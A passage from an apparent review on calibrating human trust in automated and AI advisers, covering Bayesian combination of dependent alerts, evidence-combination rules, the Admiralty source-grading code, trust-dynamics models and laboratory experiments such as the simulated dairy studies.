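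Suppose a second program, which analyses blood tests and has the same hit and false-alarm rates, also alerts. If its errors are independent of the first program's, the nurse can multiply the odds by 9 again, which gives 81 to 49, or a chance of about 62%. But if the second alert only relays the first, it would have followed the first whether or not the patient had sepsis. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the chance stays at 16%.

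Independence has a narrow meaning here. Two good programs will often agree because both are detecting sepsis, and that is fine. The problem is shared errors, for instance if both programs react to the fast pulse that many patients have after surgery. Even a little sharing matters. Suppose the second program copies the first in some fraction of cases, chosen at random, and otherwise works independently:

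| Cases in which the second program copies the first | Chance of sepsis after two alerts |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 24% |
| All | 16% |

If one program copies the other in one case out of ten, the second alert adds a third less than it would if the programs were independent. Independent programs would both raise a false alarm for only 1% of healthy patients, and this copying nearly doubles that figure.

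### When to act on a report

Whether a 16% chance is enough to act on depends on what the mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability of the event, C_M the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of acting on a false alarm, each measured against the right choice. Doing nothing costs *p* · C_M on average, and acting costs (1 − *p*) · C_F. Acting is better when

*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If missing sepsis is nine times as bad as treating someone who doesn't have it, the threshold is 10%, and the nurse should call a doctor after one alert even though the alert is probably false. If a miss is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20% and the nurse should wait for more evidence. In that case, a nurse who mistakes a relayed alert for an independent one will act too soon.

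The threshold is much higher when acting wrongly does more harm than failing to act. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* that people making decisions in war need stronger evidence when the risk to civilians is greater. If wrongly attacking a building is 99 times as bad as leaving a real military target alone, the threshold is 99%. Starting from a 2% base rate, three independent alerts like the ones above would raise the probability to 94%, which is not enough to justify an attack.

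People can often check a recommendation before acting on it. Lai, Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in *Risk, Trust, and Bias*, give a rule from earlier work for when to skip the check. If T is the probability that the recommendation is right, C_v the cost of checking and C_a the cost of wrongly accepting it, a person should accept it unchecked when

T > 1 − C_v / C_a

This rule follows because accepting information without checking it carries an average loss of (1 − T) · C_a, while checking it carries a loss of C_v. If the loss from a wrong acceptance is 20 times the loss from a check, the person should check anything they consider less than 95% likely to be right. The rule assumes that a check always reveals the truth. If it catches only half of the errors, the threshold falls to 90%, because less effective checks are worth making less often. The rule also treats trust as a probability, which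 is narrower than the attitude Lee and See meant.

### One origin counted twice

The main danger of fused information is counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose a drone's camera detects a vehicle. An analyst watching the feed writes a report, and a program copies the detection to a shared map. A commander then sees the feed, the report and the mark on the map. If the detection has the same base rate and error rates as the sepsis alert, the chance that the vehicle is hostile is 16%, but a commander who treats the three as independent sources will put it at 94%.

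This error would remain even with a more accurate camera, but a record of where each item came from lets the commander count the factor of 9 only once. Merged displays often lose that record. In *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, Luo, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue that the mathematics of merging makes earlier errors progressively harder to detect, and that people who can't see how a merged result was produced tend to accept everything or reject everything. Their paper is a narrative review and doesn't measure how often this happens.

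People may also ignore useful evidence when they don't know where it came from. Devitt and colleagues describe relief organisations that treat bystanders' messages from disaster zones as unverifiable and leave them out of decisions. Suppose each bystander's report has a likelihood ratio of 2. Ten independent reports would raise the probability of an event from 2% to 95%, but ten reposts of one photograph would raise it only to 4%. An agency reading such messages may therefore gain more from finding out who saw the event than from judging how honest each sender is.

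### Discounting unreliable sources

Bayes' rule needs a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which people often don't know. Dempster-Shafer theory lets a receiver leave some belief uncommitted. The receiver divides a total mass of 1 among the possible answers and sets of answers. Mass on the set of all possible answers, written Θ, represents ignorance.

Zhou, Martin and Pan (2017), in *Evidence combination for a large number of sources*, set out the standard way to allow for a source's reliability α, which runs from 0 to 1:

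m′(A) = α · m(A) for every answer or set A smaller than Θ

m′(Θ) = 1 − α + α · m(Θ)

Suppose a program puts 0.9 on sepsis and 0.1 on Θ, and the hospital gives it a reliability of 0.6. After discounting, sepsis has 0.54 and Θ has 0.46. The 0.36 removed from sepsis moves to Θ rather than to "no sepsis", because a source's unreliability is a reason to be less certain, not to believe the opposite. This is sensible for a source that is sometimes uninformative, but it wastes information from one that is usually wrong, like the reversed confidence signal in Li and Steyvers's experiment. A receiver using Bayes' rule could learn to believe the opposite of what such a source reports.

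Discounting matters most when sources conflict. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. Dempster's rule for combining sources multiplies their masses, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales what is left. A tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors allow, so the rule treats it as certain, even though each doctor thought it very unlikely. If the receiver first discounts each doctor's opinion using a reliability of 0.9, the result is about 47% each for meningitis and concussion, 1% for a tumour and 5% uncommitted.

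Discounting does not correct for reports that share an origin. *Combining partially independent belief functions* (2015) notes that most combination rules, including Dempster's, assume independent sources. If two discounted programs each put 0.54 on sepsis, Dempster's rule gives 0.79, even if one program copied the other. For dependent sources, the paper recommends other rules, including simple averaging and a "cautious" rule that counts only the strongest support for each answer. Both keep the figure at 0.54. But they do so even when the programs are independent and their agreement should raise it, so the receiver still has to find out where the reports came from.

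### Grouping similar sources

With many sources, even small disagreements accumulate until nearly all the belief mass is assigned to contradictions. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues group the sources that favour the same answer. Their rule combines the sources within each group, discounts each group's result according to its share of all the sources, and then combines the results.

In one example from Zhou and colleagues, five sources weakly favour answer X, with masses between 0.1 and 0.3, while a sixth assigns 0.9 to answer Y. Dempster's rule favours Y by 0.77 to 0.15. Under the grouping rule, the five sources combine to 0.64 for X, which is reduced to 0.53 by their 5/6 share of the sources, while the sixth source's 0.9 is reduced to 0.15 by its 1/6 share. In the final combination, X leads by 0.45 to 0.07. This is an improvement if most sources are reliable, as Zhou and colleagues assume,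 but if the sixth source is the only expert, the rule suppresses the right answer.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a case where the rule fails. A system has two sensors of one type and one of another, and a stray signal makes the two similar sensors malfunction and outvote the working one. The researchers suggest merging the two similar sensors first, then combining the result with the third.

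Merging similar sensors first helps, but not enough to correct the result. Suppose each sensor assigns 0.8 to its answer. Applying the rule directly gives 0.47 to the wrong answer and 0.10 to the right one. Merging the similar sensors first narrows that to 0.29 against 0.21, but the wrong answer still leads because the first merger treats the two faulty sensors as independent. If a cautious rule merges them instead, the two answers tie at 0.24. A designer therefore has to group sources by what could make them fail together, and then avoid counting agreement within a group as confirmation.

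### How intelligence services grade sources

Intelligence officers rarely know a source's error rates. Many use the Admiralty code, also called the NATO system, which grades the source with a letter and the information with a number. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, gives the definitions, shortened here:

| Source | Reliability | Information | Credibility |
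|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts, a perfect record | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, mostly valid reports | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, consistent with other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: doubts, some valid reports | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, agrees with some other information |
| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts, some valid reports | 4 | Doubtful: unconfirmed, no other information on the subject |
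| E | Unreliable: a history of invalid reports | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

In a grade such as C2, the letter rates the source as fairly reliable and the number rates the information as probably true. F means that the source has no reporting history, not that it is necessarily untrustworthy, according to American guidance reproduced in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021), but it is easy to misread as the worst grade. The first report of something new can be graded 4, or "doubtful", simply because nobody else has mentioned the subject.

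NATO doctrine tells officers to judge the letter and the number independently, and Bayes' rule suggests a good reason. The number reflects how well the report fits what is already known, much like the odds before a report arrives, while the letter indicates how far the source's word should move those odds. If an officer raises the number because the source is reliable, a reader who combines the two grades will count the source's record twice.

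### How consistently officers apply the code

Officers usually give a source and its report matching grades. In 1968, Baker, McKendry and Mace studied reports from US Army field exercises, fewer than half of which had ratings. Of the 695 joint ratings that Icard describes, 87% paired matching grades (such as A1, B2 or C3), and about three-quarters were B2. Officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations. Some correlation is natural, because reliable sources send more reports that fit the facts, but readers learn very little from a grade that most reports receive.

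A follow-up by Baker and Mace compared ratings given by officers on an intelligence course with their school's model answers. The officers differed from the school on reliability about 15% of the time and on credibility about 49% of the time. A flow diagram that led them through the rating step by step did not help.

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 Army captains how they interpreted the letter grades for a source's reliability and the number grades for a report's accuracy. He had excluded 12 others for incoherent answers. About a quarter of the 37 treated the two scales as independent, and the rest saw them as highly correlated. When the captains estimated how likely reports were to be true, the accuracy number influenced them about three times as much as the reliability letter. Each captain's estimates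 were fairly stable, but estimates varied widely between captains. Samet also asked what a "confirmed" rating should mean if a few sources merely repeat the same highly improbable item, which a reader can't detect from the rating alone.

In a later study, David Mandel and colleagues (2023) found no sign that analysts gave the number more weight than the letter when judging accuracy. Analysts who judged the same item twice were less consistent when the grades conflicted, as in A5 or E1, than when they matched. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), who ran larger experiments with 74 analysts and 175 nonexperts, warn that the earlier scoring formula may have produced this result, because it tended to give smaller errors to extreme judgements.

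Samet proposed replacing both grades with one probability that the report is true, based on all the evidence, including the source's record. Readers could then compare reports and apply a threshold based on the consequences of error. But a single number doesn't show where the evidence came from, so anyone merging several reports would still need to know their origins. Icard keeps the grades but starts with credibility and uses reliability to adjust it. This matches how Samet's captains behaved, but that doesn't show it leads to more accurate judgements.

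### Whether the code suits machines

Some researchers want to extend the code to machines. *On the Gap between Epidemiological Surveillance and Preparedness* (2020) applies it to computer systems that support decisions in epidemics. Reliability then describes sources such as infection surveys, and credibility describes the accuracy of the testing technology. Lai and colleagues propose the code as a standard for systems that identify people from their faces and other physical traits.

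The code requires a user to assess the source and the message separately, which is useful because a program with an excellent record may still produce a result that contradicts everything else known about a patient. However, a single letter is a crude summary of a machine's reliability when engineers can count its errors. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when events are rare. On the ward where 2% of patients have sepsis, a program that never alerts is right 98% of the time but misses every case. The program described earlier is more useful, although it is right only 90% of the time.

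A software update or a new type of patient can also suddenly change a machine's error rate, so its past record no longer applies, though its letter grade would stay the same. The "confirmed" grade needs particular care because two programs trained on similar data may share blind spots, and people may take their agreement as confirmation. Researchers have tested this reaction in experiments with two AI systems. For machine sources, a letter would be less useful than measured hit and false-alarm rates, the conditions under which they were measured and a list of shared components.

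### Trust as a running count

So far the source's reliability has been known or estimated, and the receiver has worked out what to believe. In practice people learn about a source by using it. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent this learning with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two running counts, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. (This α has nothing to do with the discounting factor.) The predicted trust is the curve's mean:

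trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds an amount w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. If a nurse starts with counts of 1 and 1, with w_s = 1 and w_f = 3, trust begins at 0.50. After nine successes the counts are 10 and 1, and trust is 10/11, or 0.91. One failure makes them 10 and 4, and trust drops to 0.71. Getting back to 0.91 takes 30 more successes, which bring the counts to 40 and 4.

Trust would fall faster than it rises even if the nurse weighed successes and failures equally. With counts of 10 for successes and 1 for failures, another success would raise trust by less than 0.01, while a failure given the same weight would lower it by 0.08. Someone who expects a machine to work learns more from a failure than from another success. A sharp drop in trust after an error therefore does not by itself show that a person has overreacted.

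The extra weight on failures still distorts calibration. If a machine's reliability *r* stays constant, trust in this model eventually settles at

*r* · w_s / (*r* · w_s + (1 − *r*) · w_f)

With the weights above, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time would settle at 0.75, so the nurse would undertrust it by 15 percentage points however long they used it. With equal weights, trust would settle at 0.90. The cost threshold already allows for the greater harm that failures do, so also giving failures more weight when estimating reliability would count that harm twice.

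The same model can include other people's experience. *TIP* (2023) covers teams of several people and several robots. In its model, a person's counts also change when a teammate reports how much they trust a robot. The model assumes that teammates report honestly. As with alerts, the teammate's opinion adds little if both people watched the same mission.

### How well the counts predict ratings

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who each supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials. The drones detected threats with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%, and participants rated their trust after every trial. The model predicted each person's ratings from the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings, and then one new rating every ten trials.

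The model's average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. The fitted weights confirmed that failures affected most participants' trust more than successes did. The model's error fell to 0.059 when it received a rating every two trials and rose to 0.085 when it received one every 25.

An error of 7 points out of 100 is small enough to be useful, but the comparison gave the Beta model an advantage. Guo and Yang supplied all three models with only the drones' record of success, leaving out behavioural data, such as people's interventions, that the weakest model normally uses. They also didn't compare their model with simply repeating a person's last rating, which could predict well for anyone whose trust barely changes.

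The model fit some people much better than others. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the drones' record and then settled, "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four people reported almost no trust throughout, and a model that counts successes cannot explain someone who has decided in advance not to trust the machine.

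Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume constant reliability, results that are either right or wrong, and immediate feedback. An emergency doctor may never learn whether an X-ray program was right, so the model would have no outcomes to count. A failure in the first trial also has the same effect on final trust as a failure in the tenth, so the model can't represent a lasting first impression. It doesn't distinguish a trivial error from a frightening one either. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) partly addresses this in a study of a robot clearing a table. Its equation gives each kind of event its own effect on trust, so dropping a wine glass can affect trust differently from dropping a water bottle.

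### Control-theory models

Engineers use control theory to keep a system near a target by measuring it and correcting it. Some treat trust as one more quantity to estimate and steer. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, use an equation of this form:

next trust = A · current trust + B · recent performance + G

A is how much of a person's trust carries over from one moment to the next, B is how strongly they respond to performance, and G is a constant amount that raises or lowers trust. The equation uses different values for good and bad periods, so trust can rise and fall at different rates.

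The researchers recruited 51 people to supervise a simulated group of robots searching for 30 disaster survivors. Participants reported changes in trust in steps of 5 percentage points while doing arithmetic. They fitted the equation to the first full session and tested it on the second. The researchers classed 59.2% of participants as ambivalent, 32.6% as pessimistic (quick to lose trust and slow to regain it) and 8.2% as optimistic (the reverse). These percentages match a sample of 49 rather than 51, which would put only four people in the optimistic group.

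For the pessimistic and optimistic participants, the group's equation had a lower worst-case error than equations fitted to each individual. Williams and colleagues think the individual equations reflected quirks of the first session that didn't recur. In practice, a system might therefore only need to work out which group a new user belongs to. But the pessimistic group's fitted value of B is negative, so better performance lowers predicted trust. The performance measure, based on how quickly the robots had recently found survivors, probably didn't capture what these people were reacting to.

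*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a person's trust and workload are each either high or low, and that a computer can't observe them directly. The computer infers trust from whether the person follows advice, and workload from how quickly they respond. It then chooses how much information to display, since more detail can raise trust but also takes effort to read. The paper reports that adjusting the display this way can improve the combined performance of the person and machine.

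As with the emergency doctor's second scan, compliance depends on the stakes as well as on trust, so a computer that infers trust from compliance can get it wrong. In Akash and colleagues' experiment, participants searched buildings for gunmen with a robot's advice. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. Heavy armour therefore saves time on average whenever the chance of gunmen is above 20%. If the robot recommends light armour and a participant thinks there is a 75% chance that the building is safe, the participant should still choose heavy armour, and the computer will record a rejection of the robot's advice. If the penalties are fixed, the model can learn what such rejections usually indicate about trust. But if the penalty for meeting gunmen fell to 10 seconds, the same participant, with the same trust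 in the robot, should switch to light armour, and the computer would infer that trust had risen.

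## Laboratory experiments on how trust in a machine grows and falls

Several of the best-known findings about trust in machines come from experiments in which students ran a simulated dairy. A pump sends raw milk from a vat through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater between 70 and 85°C counts towards the operator's score. Cooler milk returns to the vat, while hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator can set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and the experimenter can introduce faults in the equipment to see how the operator's trust changes.

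### Trust against self-confidence

John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments with a version of the plant that had three automatic controllers. He and his supervisor, Neville Moray, published the main results in two papers, in 1992 and 1994. In the first experiment, both brief and lasting faults affected trust over several trials rather than all at once. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, adds that trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and began to recover while the fault was still there, though it didn't return to its earlier level. The operators had probably learned to work around the fault, as an operator can when, for example, a pump always runs 10% too fast.

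The second experiment asked operators how much they trusted each controller and how confident they were that they could do its job by hand. They generally used the controller when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and otherwise took over. A model that predicted each trial partly from earlier ones accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the three controllers. Those figures are high for psychology, but trust and self-confidence explain only part of them, because the model also gave each person a fixed bias for or against automation. A third experiment found the same pattern with different faults. In the fourth, operators more often checked the controllers they distrusted.

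This comparison matters for calibration because a person can judge a machine correctly and still use it badly. An operator might correctly believe that a controller makes the right adjustment 80% of the time, but expect to manage 90% by hand. Switching the controller off is reasonable given that expectation. But if the operator's real figure is 65%, the plant loses 15 percentage points of accuracy, and more information about the controller won't help because the operator's mistake is about their own skill.

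### Faults that people can see

Muir and Moray (1996) varied the faults more systematically. The pump's response to instructions could be accurate, wrong by a constant amount or erratic, and so could its display, which gave nine combinations. The six operators, all male engineering students, trusted accurate pumps and displays most and erratic ones least. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's output. They tended to use automation they trusted and to work by hand when they did not trust it.

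Losing trust in a machine over a harmless fault can be reasonable. An erratic display is evidence that someone built or maintained the machine badly, and the next fault may cause harm.

Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment twice with Japanese students. In her version, a constant error made either the pump run or its display read 10% too high. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) is a journal version of the replication.

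| | Muir and Moray | Jieun Lee's first replication | Jieun Lee's second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Average score (share of milk pasteurised) | 97% | 94% | 87% |
| Time with the pump on automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Faults that reliably lowered overall trust | Pump and display | Display only | Display only |
| Correlation between trust and automatic use | High | .31 | .09 |

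An erratic display lowered trust by about the same amount in both replications, from 83 to 75 out of 100 in the first and from 84 to 75 in the second. A pump that ran too fast did more damage to the milk, cutting the score by about four points in the first replication and six in the second. Trust in the pump fell by similar amounts, but with so few people these drops could be due to chance. Trust therefore responded more clearly to the display fault, which operators could see, than to the pump fault, which did more harm to their results.

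Differences in equipment may explain some of the disagreement between the replications and the original experiment. The default pump rate in the replications was 20 litres per second, while a picture of the original plant shows 80. A 10% error was therefore 2 litres per second in the replications, which is easier to overlook than the 8 it would have been in the original. After the first replication, nine of the twelve participants said they had noticed errors, but they couldn't say how the pump's errors differed from the display's.

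The link between trust and use is weaker in the replications than the original study suggests. In the first replication, three people never used the automatic pump and three never turned it off, whatever the fault. The second replication also measured self-confidence in 90 experimental sessions, nine for each person. People kept the pump on automatic 31% of the time in the 33 sessions where trust exceeded self-confidence, and 25% of the time in the 49 where self-confidence was higher. John Lee and Moray would predict a difference in this direction, but a couple of people with fixed habits could produce a gap of this size.

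The replications also did not reproduce Muir and Moray's finding that faith matters early and predictability later. In Jieun Lee's studies, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at nearly every stage. Neither result deserves much confidence, because a regression on six to ten people can't reliably separate three closely related ratings.

### Whether distrust spreads

Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other function, but not to an independent component or to other systems. This is roughly how a careful user should respond, since parts of one device may share a cause of failure.

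Jieun Lee's second replication measured the first half of this finding. An erratic display lowered trust in the pump's control from 81 to 69, averaged across all states of the control. Trust in the display also fell, from 71 to 64, when the pump ran too fast. Neither effect appeared in the first replication. Operators may have been unsure which part was broken, rather than letting distrust of one part spread to the other, because a wandering readout looks much the same whether the pump is wandering or only its display.

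In a 2010 experiment by David Keller and Stephen Rice, participants flew a simulated aircraft while watching several gauges, each with its own automated aid. They were less discerning than those in the dairy experiment, and treated a perfectly reliable aid much as they treated the unreliable one beside it. The aids on a row of gauges look alike and do similar jobs, unlike a pump and a heater. This may explain why distrust spread between components here but not in the dairy. Displays that merge several sources are more like the gauges. If one sensor puts false marks on a shared map, users may start to doubt the marks from reliable sensors too, especially when all the marks look the same.

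### Searching for a camouflaged soldier

People who use a decision aid often have much less evidence of how well it performs than a pump operator who can see milk going to waste. In experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in the early 2000s, students judged whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, and an automated aid gave its own verdict. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) reports that students who had never used the aid assumed it was trustworthy, and so relied on it too much when it was worse than they were. After working with it, they trusted it less and began to ignore it, even when it was better than they were.

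A good aid can seem unreliable to a student who trusts their own eyes and never learns the correct answers. Suppose the student misjudges 20 pictures out of 100, the aid misjudges 10, and their errors are independent. They will both be wrong on 2 pictures and disagree on 26, and the aid will be right on 18 of those 26. The student will count all 26 disagreements as the aid's mistakes and notice none of their own, so an aid that is 90% accurate will seem 74% accurate.

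Dzindolet and colleagues removed this disuse by giving students continuous feedback on how the aid's performance compared with their own. The feedback worked even though it did not reveal the aid's individual decisions. The students had lacked a fair comparison, which fits the dairy finding that people weigh trust against self-confidence. The remedy requires someone who knows the right answers, and an emergency doctor, unlike an experimenter who hid the soldier, often doesn't know them.

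### Which errors cost the most trust

Trust depends partly on when errors occur. Jieun Lee cites work by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues (2012) in which errors early in people's use of an aid lowered both their trust in it and their use of it. In the running-count model described earlier, a failure on the first trial lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.20, but its timing has no lasting effect because final trust depends only on the totals. To show that first impressions last, researchers would have to give two groups the same successes and failures in a different order and compare their trust at the end.

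An experiment also has to measure trust during the task. Munjal Desai and colleagues (2013) asked people to rate their trust while they worked with a robot whose reliability dropped for a time. Questionnaires given after the run did not show the trust people had lost when reliability dropped early. An early error can also do lasting harm through the feedback loop described earlier, if people stop using the machine and so miss its later successes.

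Whether false alarms or misses do more damage is less clear than people often claim. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid monitored for system failures. False alarms made the students respond less to the aid's alarms and rely less on its silence. Misses seemed to affect only their reliance on silence. On a ward where 2% of patients have sepsis, the example of the sepsis program from the previous section shows how much of this reaction the error rates would justify.

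| Program | Chance of sepsis after an alert | Chance of sepsis without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Original (misses 10% of cases, false alarms for 10% of other patients) | 16% | 0.23% |
| Twice as many misses | 14% | 0.45% |
| Twice as many false alarms | 8% | 0.25% |

Extra false alarms halve the value of an alert but barely change how reliable silence is, so they give a nurse little reason to check patients without alerts more often. Extra misses make silence less reliable and barely affect the value of an alert, so the students' reaction to misses was about right.

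Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson (2006) found little difference between false alarms and misses in a target-detection task. Their result probably differs from Dixon and colleagues' because the students in Dixon's study had a second task, which every false alarm interrupted. If so, false alarms would be more disruptive on a busy ward than in a quiet reading room.

Madhavan and colleagues mainly studied how trust changes when an aid's errors look easy to avoid. For one group, the aid missed targets that the participants found obvious, and for another it missed only hard ones. People who had seen the aid fail on easy targets trusted it less and overruled it more on the hard ones, where they most needed help, and their own performance suffered. The cases that are hard for a machine may differ from those that are hard for people. A human colleague who can't see an obvious fracture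 is unlikely to spot a faint one, but an X-ray program might miss an obvious fracture because of an odd camera angle and still be good at finding faint ones. Its users need to know which kinds of image cause trouble, and trusting it less in general is a poor substitute for knowing that.

### Advice from AI systems

Recent experiments measure trust much more often. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) had 12 people work with a simulated AI system that searched satellite data for troop movements. The system was right 84% of the time in two of their four sessions and 67% in the other two, and nobody told them these figures. They rated their trust every 45 seconds, which produced 2,304 ratings.

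The two versions were hard to tell apart. The system issued two verdicts every half-minute, or about 24 in a six-minute trial. On average, four were wrong in the better version and eight, or a third, in the worse one. Participants had to open the underlying data to have a chance of catching the errors. They also knew that the system had information they lacked, so an apparent mistake might be their own. And they had practised with a version that was always right, so the practice had not shown them what its errors looked like.

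Trust ratings differed greatly between people, with some staying near the top or bottom of the scale throughout and others swinging across much of it within minutes. Rindfuss and colleagues predicted the ratings from brain activity, heart rate, eye movements, behaviour and background questionnaires, with a respectable typical error of 13 points out of 100. The predictions were worse for people whose data had not been used to train the model. The models used about 320 predictors on average and were trained on only 12 people, so they may have learned much that was specific to those individuals. Differences between people can also be lost in a smooth average curve of trust after an error, which could reflect a modest loss in everyone or a collapse in three people and no change in nine.

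Some people keep following advice that they say they trust less. In a 2024 experiment by Artur Klingbeil, Cassandra Grützner and Philipp Schreck, participants made choices with real money at stake. Those who knew that advice came from an AI followed it even against the available information and their own assessment, often at a cost to themselves or others. Fike and colleagues report that in this experiment, mentioned earlier, reliance fell less than stated trust after the AI made errors. They give no figures for either decline, and the two are hard to compare anyway, since stated trust is a rating and reliance is a choice.

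A gap of this kind can be rational. If a user is right 65% of the time alone and their estimate of the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, they trust the AI less but should rely on it just as much, because they still think it is more accurate than they are. Their reliance should change only when the estimate falls below 65%. This reasoning doesn't justify following advice after concluding, from the information available, that a particular answer is wrong.

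Confidently wrong answers seem especially damaging to trust. Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) showed people an AI's stated confidence, then had them bet on whether its answers were correct. Even a few confidently wrong answers reduced people's trust and their success at betting, and recovery was very slow.

Such a strong reaction makes sense if users are unsure whether the stated confidence is accurate. A user might have an AI whose answers marked 95% are right 95% of the time, or one whose answers marked 95% are right only 60% of the time. The second is eight times as likely to get such an answer wrong (40% against 5%), so one confident mistake multiplies the odds that the user has the second AI by eight. Each confident correct answer multiplies those odds by only 0.63 (60% against 95%), so it takes about five to cancel one mistake. By contrast, a wrong answer marked 60% gives the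 user almost no new information.

Like Li and Steyvers's 50 trials with immediate feedback, described earlier, these experiments break work with an AI into separate questions that have right answers. But someone who uses a language model for a month chooses the questions, checks some of the answers and ignores others, and may discover a mistake long after acting on it. The dairy results suggest that what such a person notices will matter at least as much as how often the model errs.

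### Novices, rare failures and small stakes

Participants in Jieun Lee's first replication averaged almost ten training sessions before the experiment proper, so the usual complaint that this research tests novices for an hour isn't quite fair to the dairy experiments. But they were still students, and in her second replication, four of the five people who used the automatic pump during the experiment cared more about convenience than about a high score. She suggests that professional operators, who can't ignore small errors, may base their trust on different things, and cites a study of rail operators in which predictability was important.

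The artificial error rates are a more serious problem. Experimenters need failures to happen during the experiment, so they build systems that fail often. In a satellite session of about 144 verdicts, a system that is right 67% of the time makes about 48 mistakes, while one that is right 99.9% of the time would usually make none. Trust in such reliable equipment grows over months without any visible failure, and an experiment that produces an error every few minutes reveals little about how the first failure will affect that trust.

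Small stakes are harder to correct for, because nobody can predict which way they bias the results. Trust involves being vulnerable, and a student who loses a few points for burnt milk is barely vulnerable. With more to lose, the same student might check every reading, or keep using the automatic controller for fear of being blamed for a manual mistake.

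## Experiments that compare human and machine sources

The students in the simulated dairy lost trust in an erratic pump, but they might have reacted the same way to an erratic colleague. Researchers can test whether the source matters by giving everyone identical advice and telling some people it came from a person and others it came from a machine.

### One piece of advice, two labels

Suppose 200 doctors look at the same chest X-ray, which comes with the note "probable collapsed lung". The note carries a radiologist's name for 100 of them, chosen at random, and a program's name for the rest. If 70 doctors in the first group put in a chest drain and only 50 in the second do, the name on the note is almost certainly the reason, because nothing else differed.

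Comparing real human advice with real machine advice is less informative. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) cites a study in which people rated AI-written medical answers, right or wrong, as more trustworthy than answers written by doctors. The two sets of answers also differed in wording, and people may trust a fuller or friendlier answer more, whoever wrote it.

A source's label creates expectations about its accuracy. A doctor who believes that radiologists are right more often than programs has good reason to follow the radiologist, and that belief may be correct outside the experiment. In the experiment, however, both sources are equally accurate, so if people trust them to different degrees, at least one group's trust is miscalibrated.

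Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) used this design in a simulated pasteurisation plant like the dairy. Some participants thought they were delegating control of the pump to an automatic controller and others to a human partner, but the same program ran it for everyone. Lee and See report in their review that trust predicted delegation more strongly when people thought the controller was a machine. When they thought it was a person, they also considered how they came across, and delegated more if they believed they seemed untrustworthy. How often people delegate to a colleague may therefore be a weaker sign of trust than how often they delegate to a machine.

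Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 paid volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They analysed 12 difficult pairs, of which volunteers without help judged about 75% correctly. Two other groups saw a verdict beside each pair, either "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a human or a computer. For each pair, half the volunteers in a group saw one verdict and half saw the opposite, so the verdicts gave no information about the correct answer.

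The verdicts influenced volunteers, who wrongly matched 25% of pairs showing different people when the verdict was "same person" and 17% when it was "different people". The gap was 8.7 percentage points for computer verdicts and 8.3 for human ones, so labelling a verdict as human or computer made practically no difference to its influence.

Before the task, 56% of the computer group said they trusted a computer to identify a person, and 53% of the human group said they trusted a human. Each group had just over 100 people, so the three-point difference could easily be chance. More volunteers actively distrusted other people (18%) than computers (8%), but this didn't make them any better at resisting a human's verdict.

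The verdicts changed how similar two faces had to look before a volunteer called them a match, but did not noticeably reduce volunteers' ability to tell faces apart. If the verdicts had come from an accurate algorithm, the same shift would have made the volunteers more accurate. The experiment shows that a verdict easily influences people, but not how often that influence does harm.

### Aversion and appreciation

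In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described what they called algorithm aversion. In some of their experiments, participants predicted how well business students would do from the information in their applications. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

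Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) reported the opposite and called it algorithm appreciation. In one of their experiments, about 200 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. Everyone was given the same number as advice, but they moved 45% of the way towards it if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people.

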